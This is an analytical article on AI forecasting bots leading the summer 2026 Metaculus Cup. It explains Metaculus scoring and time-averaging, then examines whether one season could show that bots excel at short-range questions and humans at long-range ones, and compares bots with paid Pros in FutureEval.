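# Short-range and long-range questions in the AI bots' win at the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

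## How does the Metaculus Cup work, and what is a long-range question in it?

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest that the website Metaculus runs three times a year. Entrants give probabilities for events in the news, such as election results, and Metaculus scores them when the outcomes are known. People and AI programs answer the same questions. Reports in September 2026 credited the AI programs, or forecasting bots, with winning that summer's Cup. According to these reports, the bots did best on short-term questions, while the top human forecasters still led on long-range ones. The claim about long-range questions needs some care, because a four-month contest can include only a certain kind of long-range question.

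### The contest and its entrants

*The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* (christian, 2025), Metaculus's announcement of the Cup, describes a contest with spring, summer and fall seasons that replaced an older quarterly one. About four new questions open each Monday, and more are added when news breaks. Many close early, but some stay open until the season ends. The first summer's questions included who would win the Tour de France, what defence spending target NATO would agree on at its summit, and whether the fintech company Revolut would have the restrictions on its UK banking licence lifted before 26 July 2025. The prize fund was $5,000, with $3,500 for accuracy and the rest for useful comments. The current season, from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, also offers $5,000.

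The reported totals for a season are a little lower than the sixty-eight questions that four a week for seventeen weeks would make. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts a season at about fifty. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), which reproduces part of a TIME article, gives sixty for summer 2025.

Anyone aged 13 or over can enter with a free account, and most entrants are amateurs. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, reports 551 entrants in summer 2025, 539 that fall and 1,130 in spring 2026. Only 51, 42 and 54 of them, respectively, forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Because most entrants skip many questions, a high rank can be less impressive than it looks. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th in summer 2025, which puts it in the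 top 7% of all entrants but in the bottom third of those who answered most of the questions.

A bot is a program that researches a question and submits a probability without human help. It consists of a language model, such as GPT or Claude, and a scaffold, which is the code around the model that directs its searches, prompts, repeated runs and final adjustments. The scaffold can be very thin. The bots that Metaculus runs as a yardstick get a summary of recent news and a fixed prompt, which casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. The prompt asks how much time remains until the outcome, what will happen if nothing changes, how the answer could turn out to be No and how it could turn out to be Yes. Then it asks for a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won a separate bots-only tournament in spring 2026, has a much thicker scaffold. By its maker's account it runs several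 kinds of search in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the forecasts from multiple runs. For one Cup question, a bot from the company Preseen worked through election results in Amharic from PDFs that Ethiopia's election board had published, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with Preseen.)

Bots compete in the Cup only for rank, since Metaculus does not pay them Cup prizes. The competition rules of Metaculus (2025) let people use AI tools as long as the final forecast reflects their own decision, and de Neufville writes that top forecasters already do. A person near the top of the leaderboard may therefore well have used a language model.

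Comparisons between bots and "the best humans" use two groups of experts. Pro forecasters are people whom Metaculus pays to forecast, often as a human benchmark. Metaculus picks them based on their records over several years. Each has forecast at least 176 resolved questions, meaning questions with an official outcome, and the median Pro has forecast over 900. Superforecasters are people who were exceptionally accurate in the tournaments run by the political scientist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, or later by their company, Good Judgment, which requires 100 questions for certification. One person can be both, and writers mix the terms. Astral Codex Ten, for example, describes the Pros as "top professional superforecasters". The distinction matters for reading results because Metaculus measures bots against Pros, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity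 with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses superforecasters, whose predictions the institute last collected in 2024.

### How Metaculus scores a forecast

All of the site's scores start from the logarithmic score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines like this:

log score = ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the entrant gave to what actually happened. If an entrant says 80% and the event happens, p is 0.8; if it does not happen, p is 0.2. A forecast of 100% on the right answer scores 0 and everything else scores below that. The log score is "proper", which means that an entrant does best on average by reporting the probability that they really believe. (Some other rules that look sensible, such as simply awarding p points, reward exaggeration.)

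The Cup ranks people by peer score, which compares an entrant's log score with everyone else's on the same question. For an entrant with n rivals, whose probabilities for the actual outcome were q₁ to qₙ:

peer score = 100 × [ln(p) − (ln(q₁) + … + ln(qₙ)) / n]

Suppose an entrant forecasts 80% and its only rival forecasts 60%. If the event happens, the entrant scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about +29. If it does not, the entrant scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. Because the loss is more than twice the gain, forecasting 80% against this rival gains points on average only if the event's true chance is above about 71%. If the true chance is 80%, the average gain is about 9 points. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a good scaffold added 5 to 11 peer points per question in the fall 2025 bot tournament.

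The penalty for a wrong forecast grows steeply near certainty. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.9 points if it is right and loses about 230 more if it is wrong. Metaculus limits this loss by keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, but one confident mistake can still cancel the points gained from weeks of good forecasts.

At any given moment, the peer scores on a question add up to zero, so an entrant's score depends on who else entered. The same forecasts would score higher against beginners than against experts.

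Research on forecasting more often uses the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Researchers average it over many questions, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus crowd's combined forecast scored 0.108.

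A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can have it without knowing anything about any particular question. Metaculus reports that 70% of questions on its main feed resolve No, so a person who answered 30% to every one of them would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Forecasters also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, an analysis of results from the third quarter of 2024, found that the bots' forecasts averaged 21 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No. The Pros' gap was noticeably larger.

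### Missed days and the crowd's forecast

The peer score in the example above is for one moment. In the Cup, Metaculus averages it over every moment between a question's opening and its scheduled close, so each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. An entrant scores zero for the time before their first forecast. If the event happens on the last day, someone who enters 80% only at the halfway point, against the same rival, gets about +14 instead of +29.

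Time after an early resolution also counts as zero. This rule stops entrants from exploiting questions that can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without it, an entrant could forecast nearly 100% at first, collect a full score if the landing came early, and switch to a low forecast later if it didn't. The rule also means that a correct forecast can earn very little. If a question is scheduled to last 119 days and resolves Yes on day 12, the entrant at 80% keeps about 3 of the 29 points.

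The *Scores FAQ* describes forecasts as standing until the entrant changes them, but the general FAQ at Metaculus describes a newer default, under which a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's life unless the entrant renews it. The entrant then scores zero until they forecast again. On a question that is open all season, 10% is about twelve days. On a one-week question it is about seventeen hours, so a person who answers on Monday morning and forgets about it no longer has a forecast standing by Tuesday. Entrants can change this setting, and the leaders presumably know about it, but a program can renew its forecasts on a timer and a person with a job cannot do so as easily. Bots could therefore gain points on short questions by renewing their forecasts on time, without being any better at judging what will happen. The TIME passage that Guild of Scientific Troubadours reproduces calls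 the credit for coverage, the share of a question's life during which an entrant has a forecast standing, an unfair advantage for the machines.

Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores on all the questions, with less weight on questions that are closely correlated with others. An unanswered question adds zero, so strong forecasters lose points by skipping questions. The maker of one bot estimated the loss from missing ten questions in the bot tournament at about 150 points. Prize money is proportional to the square of the total, so an entrant with twice the points of another gets four times the money. Because each question's score is an average over time, a question that was open for a week can affect the ranking as much as one that was open for four months.

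Metaculus combines people's current forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. It leaves bots out by default and hides the median from entrants for a while after a question opens. In the Cup's quarterly predecessor, this period typically lasted one to three days, according to Metaculus. Anyone can see the median after that, and the Cup's landing page for summer 2025 advised entrants to look at it. Copying it works quite well, because the median beats most of the individual forecasters. The separate bot tournament prevents this by scoring only the forecast that stands when the median is revealed. If the Cup still hides the median for one to three days, that is a large part of a one-week question but less than 3% of a season-long one. Results on the longest Cup questions would then mostly come from people and bots who could see the crowd's forecast.

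### Horizon

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date on which the outcome becomes known, so forecasts on the same question can have different horizons. One question from summer 2025 was whether Norway would announce a replacement design for a class of frigates before September. Someone who answered on 5 May, when the season began, was looking seventeen weeks ahead, while someone who first answered on 25 August was looking one week ahead. Sorting questions by their total length would put both answers in the "long" group, although the second person had an easier task and probably much more news to go on.

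How short a forecast's horizon can get depends on when the question closes. A Metaculus question can stop taking forecasts long before its outcome is due, so that even the last forecast has a long horizon. But for events that may or may not happen by a deadline, Metaculus's guidelines call for closing the question shortly before it resolves, so the horizon shrinks almost to zero while the question is still open.

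"Long-range" in the Cup can only mean weeks or a few months, because a season lasts about four months. No ordinary Cup forecast can look much further ahead than that, and only questions from the opening week come close. The typical horizon is far shorter. If questions opened at a steady rate and all ran to the season's last day, the average question would last about sixty days. Averaged over that question's life, a forecast on it would have about thirty days left to run. Many questions close early, so the real average is probably below a month.

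In ordinary speech, a long-range question is one about events years away. Metaculus hosts such questions outside the Cup, including one on which of several AI futures will arrive before 2050. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial bots whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States will halve by 2040. One bot gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the wording. The three forecasts are close, but it may take until 2040 to find out whether they were good.

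## What happened in the summer 2026 Cup, and what was reported about horizon?

A bot was in first place shortly before the summer 2026 Cup closed, little more than a year after the best bot had come 25th. The claim that bots did best on short-range questions is much harder to trace than that rise, and it could mean several things.

### From 25th place to first

In June 2025 the highest-placed bot in the Cup, which Metaculus had built on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, came 25th, according to the TIME passage that Guild of Scientific Troubadours reproduces. In the summer 2025 season a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants and was the first bot to reach the top ten. Ben Wilson, a Metaculus engineer who compares bots with people, warned against reading too much into this result because the contest was small and most entrants were amateurs.

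Mantic did better still in the fall 2025 Cup, which ended in January 2026. It came fourth in a field of 539. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from another startup, Preseen, came third behind two people, and the bots manticAI and laertes also made the top ten.

In July, while the summer 2026 Cup was under way, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave bots a 15% chance of winning it and a 95% chance of winning a Cup before 2030.

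By 20 August a bot was in the lead. De Neufville published the top of that day's leaderboard, which is an interim result and not the final one:

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Entrant | Bot or person | Points | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 | – |
| 2 | benshindel (Ben Shindel) | Person | 620.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 | 73.0 |
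| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 | 103.9 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 | 127.6 |

Two more bots held places between sixth and tenth, so bots and people had five of the top ten places each.

A 40-point lead is not large, because a single question could reverse it. If Shindel gave 90% to what happened on one remaining question and laertes gave 60%, and both kept those forecasts the whole time the question was open, Shindel would gain about 100 × ln(0.9/0.6), or 40.5 points, on laertes and take first place. The September reports that bots won are consistent with the August table, but the table did not guarantee that result. De Neufville wrote before the Cup closed and does not say how many entrants or questions it had that summer.

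The table's date also matters for horizon, because an interim leaderboard leaves out undecided questions. Late in a season, these include most of the questions that run until the final day, some of which are the longest in the contest. The August standings therefore came mainly from shorter questions, plus any long ones that resolved early. If people were much better than bots on the season-long questions, Shindel and the other leading humans should have gained somewhat on the bots at the end. Comparing the August table with the final one would still be a crude test, because short questions from late August resolved in the same days.

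Mantic built manticAI, but de Neufville does not name the makers of two other leading bots, laertes and cassi. A leaderboard alone does not show which language model a bot uses, or how much of its score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Without knowing this about laertes, it is hard to learn from its success how to build a good forecaster.

It is also unclear how much of the bots' success would repeat. Preseen's bot placed third in the spring but was about 40th in July, according to Astral Codex Ten. A bot is unlikely to have become so much worse at forecasting within a few months, so luck probably explains much of the fall. De Neufville mentions the spring result but not the summer one. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten, Shindel and MarcosO, were in the top ten again in July, along with the bots manticAI and laertes. De Neufville compares the bots' recent tournament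 results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are the equals of human forecasters.

The summer Cup is easy to confuse with Metaculus's summer bot tournament, in which people came out slightly ahead. The bot tournament has a $50,000 prize fund, and Metaculus (2026) schedules it to match the Cup's seasons. Its bots compete against a panel of ten paid Pros, whereas in the Cup they compete against whoever decides to enter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but that the Pros' lead as a team over the ten best bots was far too small to rule out chance. A bot may have beaten all the humans in the summer Cup, but none did in the bot tournament.

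### The September reports

The best-known report of the Cup result is The Economist's article of 16 September 2026, "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, links to it in a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). He writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions, and gives the Cup as one of two examples. The Economist's headline is more cautious, and "some of the best" fits the August table, where people held second and third place. Neither the headline nor Alexander's sentence distinguishes between short and long horizons.

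Alexander then asks where the bots' success might fade, but he divides the questions by type. A traditional question might be whether a party will win the next election, and a conditional one might be how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that bots were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Conditional questions can have short or long horizons, so this is not evidence for the reported split between short-range and long-range questions, although a reader could easily take "harder questions" to mean "longer-range questions".

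In another mid-September article, the Financial Times column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) drew his evidence from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, rather than from the Cup. On its index, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always said 50% would score 50. The best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Harford's main reservation is that the two groups answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

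Harford shows how much difficulty can vary by contrasting two questions: whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October, and whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. The Scottish question is far easier, and its horizon is weeks, compared with more than four years for the Russian one. If near-term questions are usually easier, "bots are strongest on short-term questions" could be true simply because everyone is more accurate on them. The more interesting claim is that bots do worse relative to the best people as the horizon grows. Checking that requires the scores of both groups at each horizon.

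In September, Metaculus published a report on the spring 2026 bot tournament, which found that the Pros were still ahead on questions that resolved between January and May. Readers that month could therefore have seen both that bots had won the Cup and that top humans still led. A difference in horizon is not an obvious explanation for the two results, because the bot tournament's questions also resolved within months. A simpler explanation is that the bots were compared with ordinary entrants in the Cup and with a panel of Pros in the bot tournament.

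Nobody appears to have published Cup scores broken down by horizon. It is also unclear who first said that bots were strongest on short-term questions and people on long-range ones, or how they worded it. Without the scores, we can't tell whether the claim summarises an analysis or someone's impression.

De Neufville, who has worked on one of the competing bots, says that the bots cannot read some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He does not list long horizons as a weakness, though one might expect him to if the split were obvious to people close to the contest. The omission is weak evidence, because he was writing before the season ended and wasn't trying to be exhaustive.

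In July, Astral Codex Ten described a split by subject, not by horizon. Its best guess was that bots were very slightly better than top humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else. Part of the evidence was Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance, in which Preseen's bot beat every human entrant. A difference between subjects could look like a difference between horizons if a contest's financial questions tend to be settled sooner than its political ones. Telling the two apart would require results for each question.

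### What the claim could mean

The most natural reading of the claim is that bots did better than people on the Cup's short questions and worse on its season-long ones. The published totals cannot confirm or refute this. For illustration, if laertes earned its 660 points on thirty short questions and twenty long ones, it could have averaged 22 points on the short questions and zero on the long ones, or 15 on the short and 10.5 on the long. Both add up to 660, though the first is a much sharper split. Shindel's total could also be split in different ways, and the claim depends on comparing the two forecasters. Even with separate scores for short and long questions, one season might have too few questions to settle the matter.

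Alternatively, the split could be between early and late forecasts on the same question. Perhaps people were better in May at judging what would happen by the end of August, and bots caught up or pulled ahead as the date approached and more news came in. This is plausible. De Neufville mentions that Preseen's bot monitored Vatican newsletters for changes to the Pope's travel schedule, and a program can keep doing this every day. But the Cup's scores don't show whether this happened, because they average over the whole time a question is open. An entrant who is 10 points ahead of the field throughout gets a score of 10, and so does an entrant who is 10 points behind for the first half and 30 ahead for the second.

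Testing this version would require comparing the bots' and people's standing forecasts at fixed times before the outcome, such as sixty, thirty and seven days. The comparison would use the same questions at each time, so it would avoid the problem that long-range questions may be harder or about other subjects. None of the accounts of the summer Cup includes such a comparison.

The claim may also have been about forecasting in general rather than the Cup's own questions. A journalist or forecaster might have meant that bots now win contests about the coming weeks and months, while people are still better at questions about the coming years. Astral Codex Ten comes closest to saying this. In its July post, Alexander wrote that superforecasters have been tested plenty on questions such as whether two countries will go to war in the next year, but that there is less data on "long-term, society-wide,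 and truly weird events". He was confident that AI forecasters would beat the average person on these events, but unsure whether they would beat the smart people a reader personally trusts.

That is only a doubt about the bots, since there has hardly been time to find out whether people forecast better at long range. The bots that led the 2026 Cup are too new for their forecasts about 2030 to have come due, except where an event settles the question early. People have been recording forecasts for much longer, but their track record alone cannot show that they beat a bot that did not exist at the time.

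Alexander tried one question of this kind, on the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The forecast from FutureSearch's bot was 1%, and the forecast from Preseen's was 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, did not give up hope, because he thought the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, but the bots' low forecasts are no evidence of that, and the summer Cup has no bearing on it.

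## Could one season of the Cup show a difference by horizon?

One season could probably show a difference by horizon only if the difference were very large. A season has about fifty questions, and the reported claim compares the bots' lead over people on short questions with their lead or deficit on long ones. The split is the difference between those two gaps. If bots beat people by 6 points per question on short questions and lose by 4 on long ones, the split is 10 points.

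A leaderboard shows who scored the most points in a season, but not necessarily whether bots are better at one horizon than another. When there are few questions, luck can hide a real difference in ability or make one appear where none exists.

### How large the split would have to be

The calculation depends on how much the gap between bots and people varies from question to question. Nobody seems to have published this for the Cup, but a figure for the separate bot tournament follows from Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. On 99 questions from spring 2026, the average gap between a team of ten bots and a team of ten Pros had a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 points. Such an interval reaches about two standard errors to each side of the average. (The standard error is roughly how far luck typically moves a measured average from its true value.) So:

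standard error = (2.37 + 4.87) / (2 × 1.98) ≈ 1.8 points

spread per question = 1.8 × √99 ≈ 18 points

"Spread" here means the standard deviation, a measure of how far the gap on a single question typically lies from the average gap.

Now suppose that a Cup season has 25 short and 25 long questions, with the same spread. The average gap in each group has a standard error of 18/√25, or 3.6 points. The split inherits the uncertainty of both:

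standard error of the split = √(3.6² + 3.6²) ≈ 5.1 points

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 10 points here. If the true split were 10 points, the measured split would be significant only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. If the true split were 5 points, the measured split would be significant in about one season in six. One season of the Cup could therefore easily fail to show a split as big as the whole benefit of a good scaffold.

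For the same fifty questions, the standard error of the bots' overall lead is about 2.5 points, half that of the difference between their short-range and long-range leads. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall lead would take four times as many questions.

The spread may also be larger than 18 points. In the bot tournament's summer report, Wilson gives a gap of 0.26 points and a p-value of 0.935, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if the teams were equally good. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, and so a spread of about 32 points if the Pros again answered roughly 100 questions. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 implies a spread of about 42 points.

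| Spread per question, and where it comes from | Standard error of the split (25 short, 25 long) | Smallest significant split | True split that a season would detect four times in five | Questions needed to detect a true 10-point split four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (spring 2026) | 5 | 10 | 14 | about 100 |
| 32 (summer 2026, if about 100 questions) | 9 | 18 | 25 | about 320 |
| 42 (second quarter of 2025) | 12 | 23 | 33 | about 550 |

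Reliably detecting a 10-point split takes two full seasons even on the most favourable line, and eleven seasons, or almost four years, on the least favourable.

These figures assume that all questions count equally, that results on different questions are independent, and that the gap between bot and human scores varies as much in the Cup as in the bot tournament. The tournament figures are for teams of ten, whose combined forecasts are steadier than an individual's, so the gap between a single bot and a single person would probably vary more. But the Cup also averages scores over a question's life and lets entrants see the crowd's forecast, which should bring scores closer together. An even division between short and long questions gives the smallest standard error for the difference between them. With 40 short questions and 10 long ones, it rises from 5.1 to 6.4 points.

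The uncertainty is larger still for one bot. The interval for GreeneiBot2's average peer score on the spring questions implies a spread of about 30 points per question. If the scores of the August leader, laertes, varied as much, and the Cup had thirty short and twenty long questions, the difference between its short-range and long-range averages would have a standard error of nearly 9 points. If laertes averaged 15 points on short questions and 10.5 on long ones, the difference could easily be due to chance, but averages of 22 and zero would be hard to explain by chance, at least if the comparison had been planned beforehand.

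### Updating and time-averaged scores

Metaculus acknowledges in an essay on the design of its scores that people may score poorly because they didn't have time to update their forecasts, rather than because of poor judgment. The bots' advantage in updating could make them look better on short questions or on long ones, depending on how people fall behind.

Some people check their forecasts regularly, but not every hour. Suppose news breaks that should raise a forecast from 50% to 90%. A bot updates at once, and a person updates two days later. If the event happens, the bot is about 59 points ahead during those two days. Two days is 29% of a one-week question, so the bot gains about 17 points on the person. On a seventeen-week question, it gains 1 point. The bot would look much stronger at short range even though both forecasters drew the same conclusion from the news.

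Other people lose interest and stop updating their forecasts. For example, the right forecast on whether something will happen by the end of August might be 30% at the start. If the event is equally likely to happen at any time, the right forecast falls steadily towards zero while it hasn't happened. If it still hasn't happened by the deadline, a bot that lowered its forecast to match gains about 18 points on a person who kept renewing 30%. The bot loses a similar amount if the event does happen, but that is less likely, and on average the bot comes out 6 or 7 points ahead. The same is true of a one-week question, but a person can keep up with that in a few visits to the site, while a season-long question takes months of visits. This neglect would therefore help bots most on long questions, and could hide a real human advantage there.

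People near the top of the leaderboard probably lose more points by reacting slowly than by neglecting their forecasts for months, because few could rank that high with such neglect. If so, differences in updating would tend to produce the reported split.

Metaculus has suggested a measure that would remove most of this effect, though not as a way of studying horizon. It would rank people by the forecast they have standing when 10% of a question's life has passed, which is about day 12 for a season-long question. A forecaster could then do well without following the news for months. Applying the same measure to the Cup's existing records would show whether bots were ahead from the beginning or gained their lead by updating their forecasts.

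Early resolutions also distort the comparison, because the time remaining after a question resolves counts as zero. If a bot is 10 points ahead of people at every moment of every question, it finishes 10 points ahead on a one-week question that runs to its scheduled close, but only 5 ahead on a season-long question that resolves halfway through. The crowd's visible forecast probably also shrinks leads on long questions, since everyone can copy it for most of the time they are open. A bot with the same advantage at every horizon could therefore appear strongest on short questions. Neither effect can explain people being ahead on long questions, because both shrink a lead without reversing it.

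### Different questions at different horizons

The Cup's short questions differ from its long ones in more than the time they have to run. If the financial questions were settled sooner than the others, the bots' possible edge in finance would contribute to the reported split. But Astral Codex Ten guessed that the edge was tiny, and nobody has published the mix of subjects in the summer Cup.

The format of the questions could matter too. Some ask for a number, and entrants answer with a curve showing how likely each value is. According to Metaculus, some bot makers have exploited questions whose answer has to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. A bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none on the fractions between them, whereas a person has to shape the curve by clicking on a screen. The bot therefore scores higher without knowing more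 about Airbus. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the trick. Any it missed in the Cup would favour bots, and those questions would probably be short-range if they were mostly about monthly statistics.

Several questions can also depend on one event. A war might affect whether a ceasefire holds, whether two leaders meet and what oil costs in August, and a forecaster who misjudges the war may lose points on all three. If the 25 long questions form five groups of five, and the gaps between bots and people within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 25 questions contain about as much information as eight independent ones. The standard error of the split then rises from 5 points to about 7. Metaculus gives such questions less weight in the rankings, which limits how much one event can affect the totals but doesn't replace the missing information. A large accidental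 split therefore becomes more likely, in favour of either side.

### Lucky winners

The winner of any large contest is likely to have been both skilled and lucky. With a spread of 30 points per question, luck typically moves an entrant's total over fifty questions by about 210 points. If fifty entrants were all exactly average and their luck was independent, the best of them would be expected to finish with about 480 points. Fifth place in the August table had 533. Cup scores may vary less, for the reasons above, but luck could still account for a large part of a leading score.

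Metaculus has run into this problem in its own rankings. According to the Metaculus essay, when it first ranked people by average peer score, the "winners" had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone who has answered fewer than 40. It also considered awarding medals for three-month and six-month periods (one a little shorter than a Cup season, the other longer), but rejected the idea because there were too few questions and luck mattered far too much. *AI forecasting in 2026* acknowledges that top bots' placings in recent Cups may also be noise, given the small samples and the number of comparisons.

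Luck has the most effect on the questions where scores vary most. In the Cup these may well be the short-range questions, because early resolution and copying reduce the differences between scores on long-range ones. A bot that won partly by luck would then tend to look best at short range, whatever its real strengths.

The other half of the claim, that top humans led on long-range questions, has a different weakness if "top" means those who scored best on those questions, because many more people than bots enter the Cup. If 45 people and 5 bots were equally good, a person would have the highest long-range score nine times out of ten. The same would be true on short-range questions. But if bots are slightly better at every horizon, a person is most likely to come first by luck where there are fewest questions, and that could easily be at long range. A fairer test would choose the people and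 the bots by their results in earlier seasons and then compare the two groups' averages.

### Choosing the split afterwards

An analyst can divide a season's questions by horizon, subject, region, format or month. Even with no true differences, ten independent divisions would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Dividing by horizon also requires choosing a cutoff, since "short" could mean resolving within a week, within a month or before July.

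In the bot tournament, the gap between numeric and yes-or-no questions has already reversed. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team did about 8 points worse against the Pros on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions. In the next comparison, in spring 2026, Metaculus found that it did about 6 points better on numeric ones, which gave no support to the idea that numbers are a special weakness of bots. The bots may have improved at numbers, but the standard error of the spring figure is more than 4 points on the assumptions used above, and Metaculus advises readers not to give these comparisons much credence.

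A split that people notice because it is large is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose the true split is 5 points and analysts mention it only when it is statistically significant. With a standard error of 5.1, the splits they mention will average about 13 points, more than twice the true value. This selection favors the September claim only because people happened to report that split. If the bots had done unusually well on long questions, it would have exaggerated that result instead.

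### Reasons to take the report seriously anyway

One season can still provide some evidence. If an analyst chose the dividing line in advance and found a 10-point split, that result would be nearly seven times as likely with a true split of 10 points as with no split. Someone who already had good reason to expect bots to weaken at longer horizons could reasonably become more confident of that.

Agreement among several bots would help more. If all five bots in August's top ten were ahead of the same group of people on short questions and behind them on long ones, one bot's quirks could not explain the pattern. But the five results would not be independent, because the bots answered the same questions and may use the same language models, which could lead them to misjudge the same long questions. In Metaculus's survey after the spring bot tournament, the ten highest-placed bot makers who responded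 all used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used GPT-5.4.

The best evidence would be a difference between short-range and long-range questions that repeats across seasons, since each season brings new questions. The bots have done well overall in more than one season, but there is no such record for the difference by range. If bots had no particular weakness at long range, they would still appear to have one by chance in about half of all seasons, but in five seasons in a row only about 3% of the time.

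Some of the data needed for a better test already exist. The bot tournament has 300 to 500 questions a season, according to Metaculus, although the Pros answered only 99 of the spring questions. It scores only the forecast in place when a question closes, which removes the reward for constant updating. Metaculus broke down the spring results by question format but not by horizon, and it invites researchers to request its data.

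The fall 2026 Cup could also provide a test if someone specified beforehand which questions count as short, which entrants to compare and how to score them. With 25 questions of each kind and a spread of 18, testing only for a split in the reported direction would lower the significance threshold from 10 points to about 8.4. The test would then detect a true 10-point split about 60% of the time.

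## How do bots compare with top humans in larger tests?

By the summer of 2026, the best bots were roughly level with top human forecasters in both of the large projects that compare them, FutureEval (the current name of Metaculus's bot tournaments) and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Both use more questions than a season of the Cup, but neither has much evidence yet on questions about events years away.

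### Bots against Pros in FutureEval

Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the project, lists three parts: a leaderboard of standard models that all get the same prompt, tournaments for bots, and human forecasts for comparison. A small bot tournament starts every two weeks, but the Pros take part only in the larger seasonal one.

*FutureEval Spring Results*, the full text of Wilson's report on the spring 2026 tournament, explains how the comparison works. Metaculus released one question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer it. It later threw out 30 of the 327 questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

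The 99 questions the Pros answered were a roughly random sample of the rest. The Pros had three days for each one, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Both groups therefore forecast at nearly the same time, and any advantage from fresher news went to the bots.

Metaculus then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, which on yes-or-no questions was the median of the members' forecasts. All ten Pros were on the human team. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that ranked highest on the questions the Pros did not answer. Ranking the bots on the shared questions, which were used to compare the teams, would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on them.

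If b is the bot team's probability for what actually happened and h is the human team's, then:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

A negative score means that the Pros did better. If an event happens and the Pros had said 80%, a score of −20 means that the bots had said about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means that they had said 79%. The average scores so far, from *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's summer report, are:

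| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from p = 0.935) |

The Pros have come out ahead every time, but their last two leads are tiny. The bots gained 19 points on the Pros between mid-2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Metaculus reports no comparison with Pros between those two seasons, so it is hard to say when the bots caught up or whether they did so gradually. The further change of one point between spring and summer is not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

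If the true gap was the same in both 2026 seasons, combining the two results gives an estimate of about −1, with an interval of roughly −4 to 2. The Pros may still be slightly better, but probably by no more than a forecaster gains by giving 80% instead of 77% to something that happens.

In spring, the Pros scored higher than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance on every question. But a team can win most questions without being much more accurate, because a team that makes slightly bolder forecasts tends to win often by a little and lose rarely by a lot. Suppose an event has a 93% chance of happening, the Pros say 96% and the bots say 90%. The Pros finish about 6 points ahead if it happens and about 92 behind if it doesn't. They win 93% of such questions, but over many of them the two teams' total scores are about even. Consistent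 with this, Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

Only the best bots nearly tied with the Pros. In summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top ten bots did in 2024.

### Winning the Cup without beating the Pros

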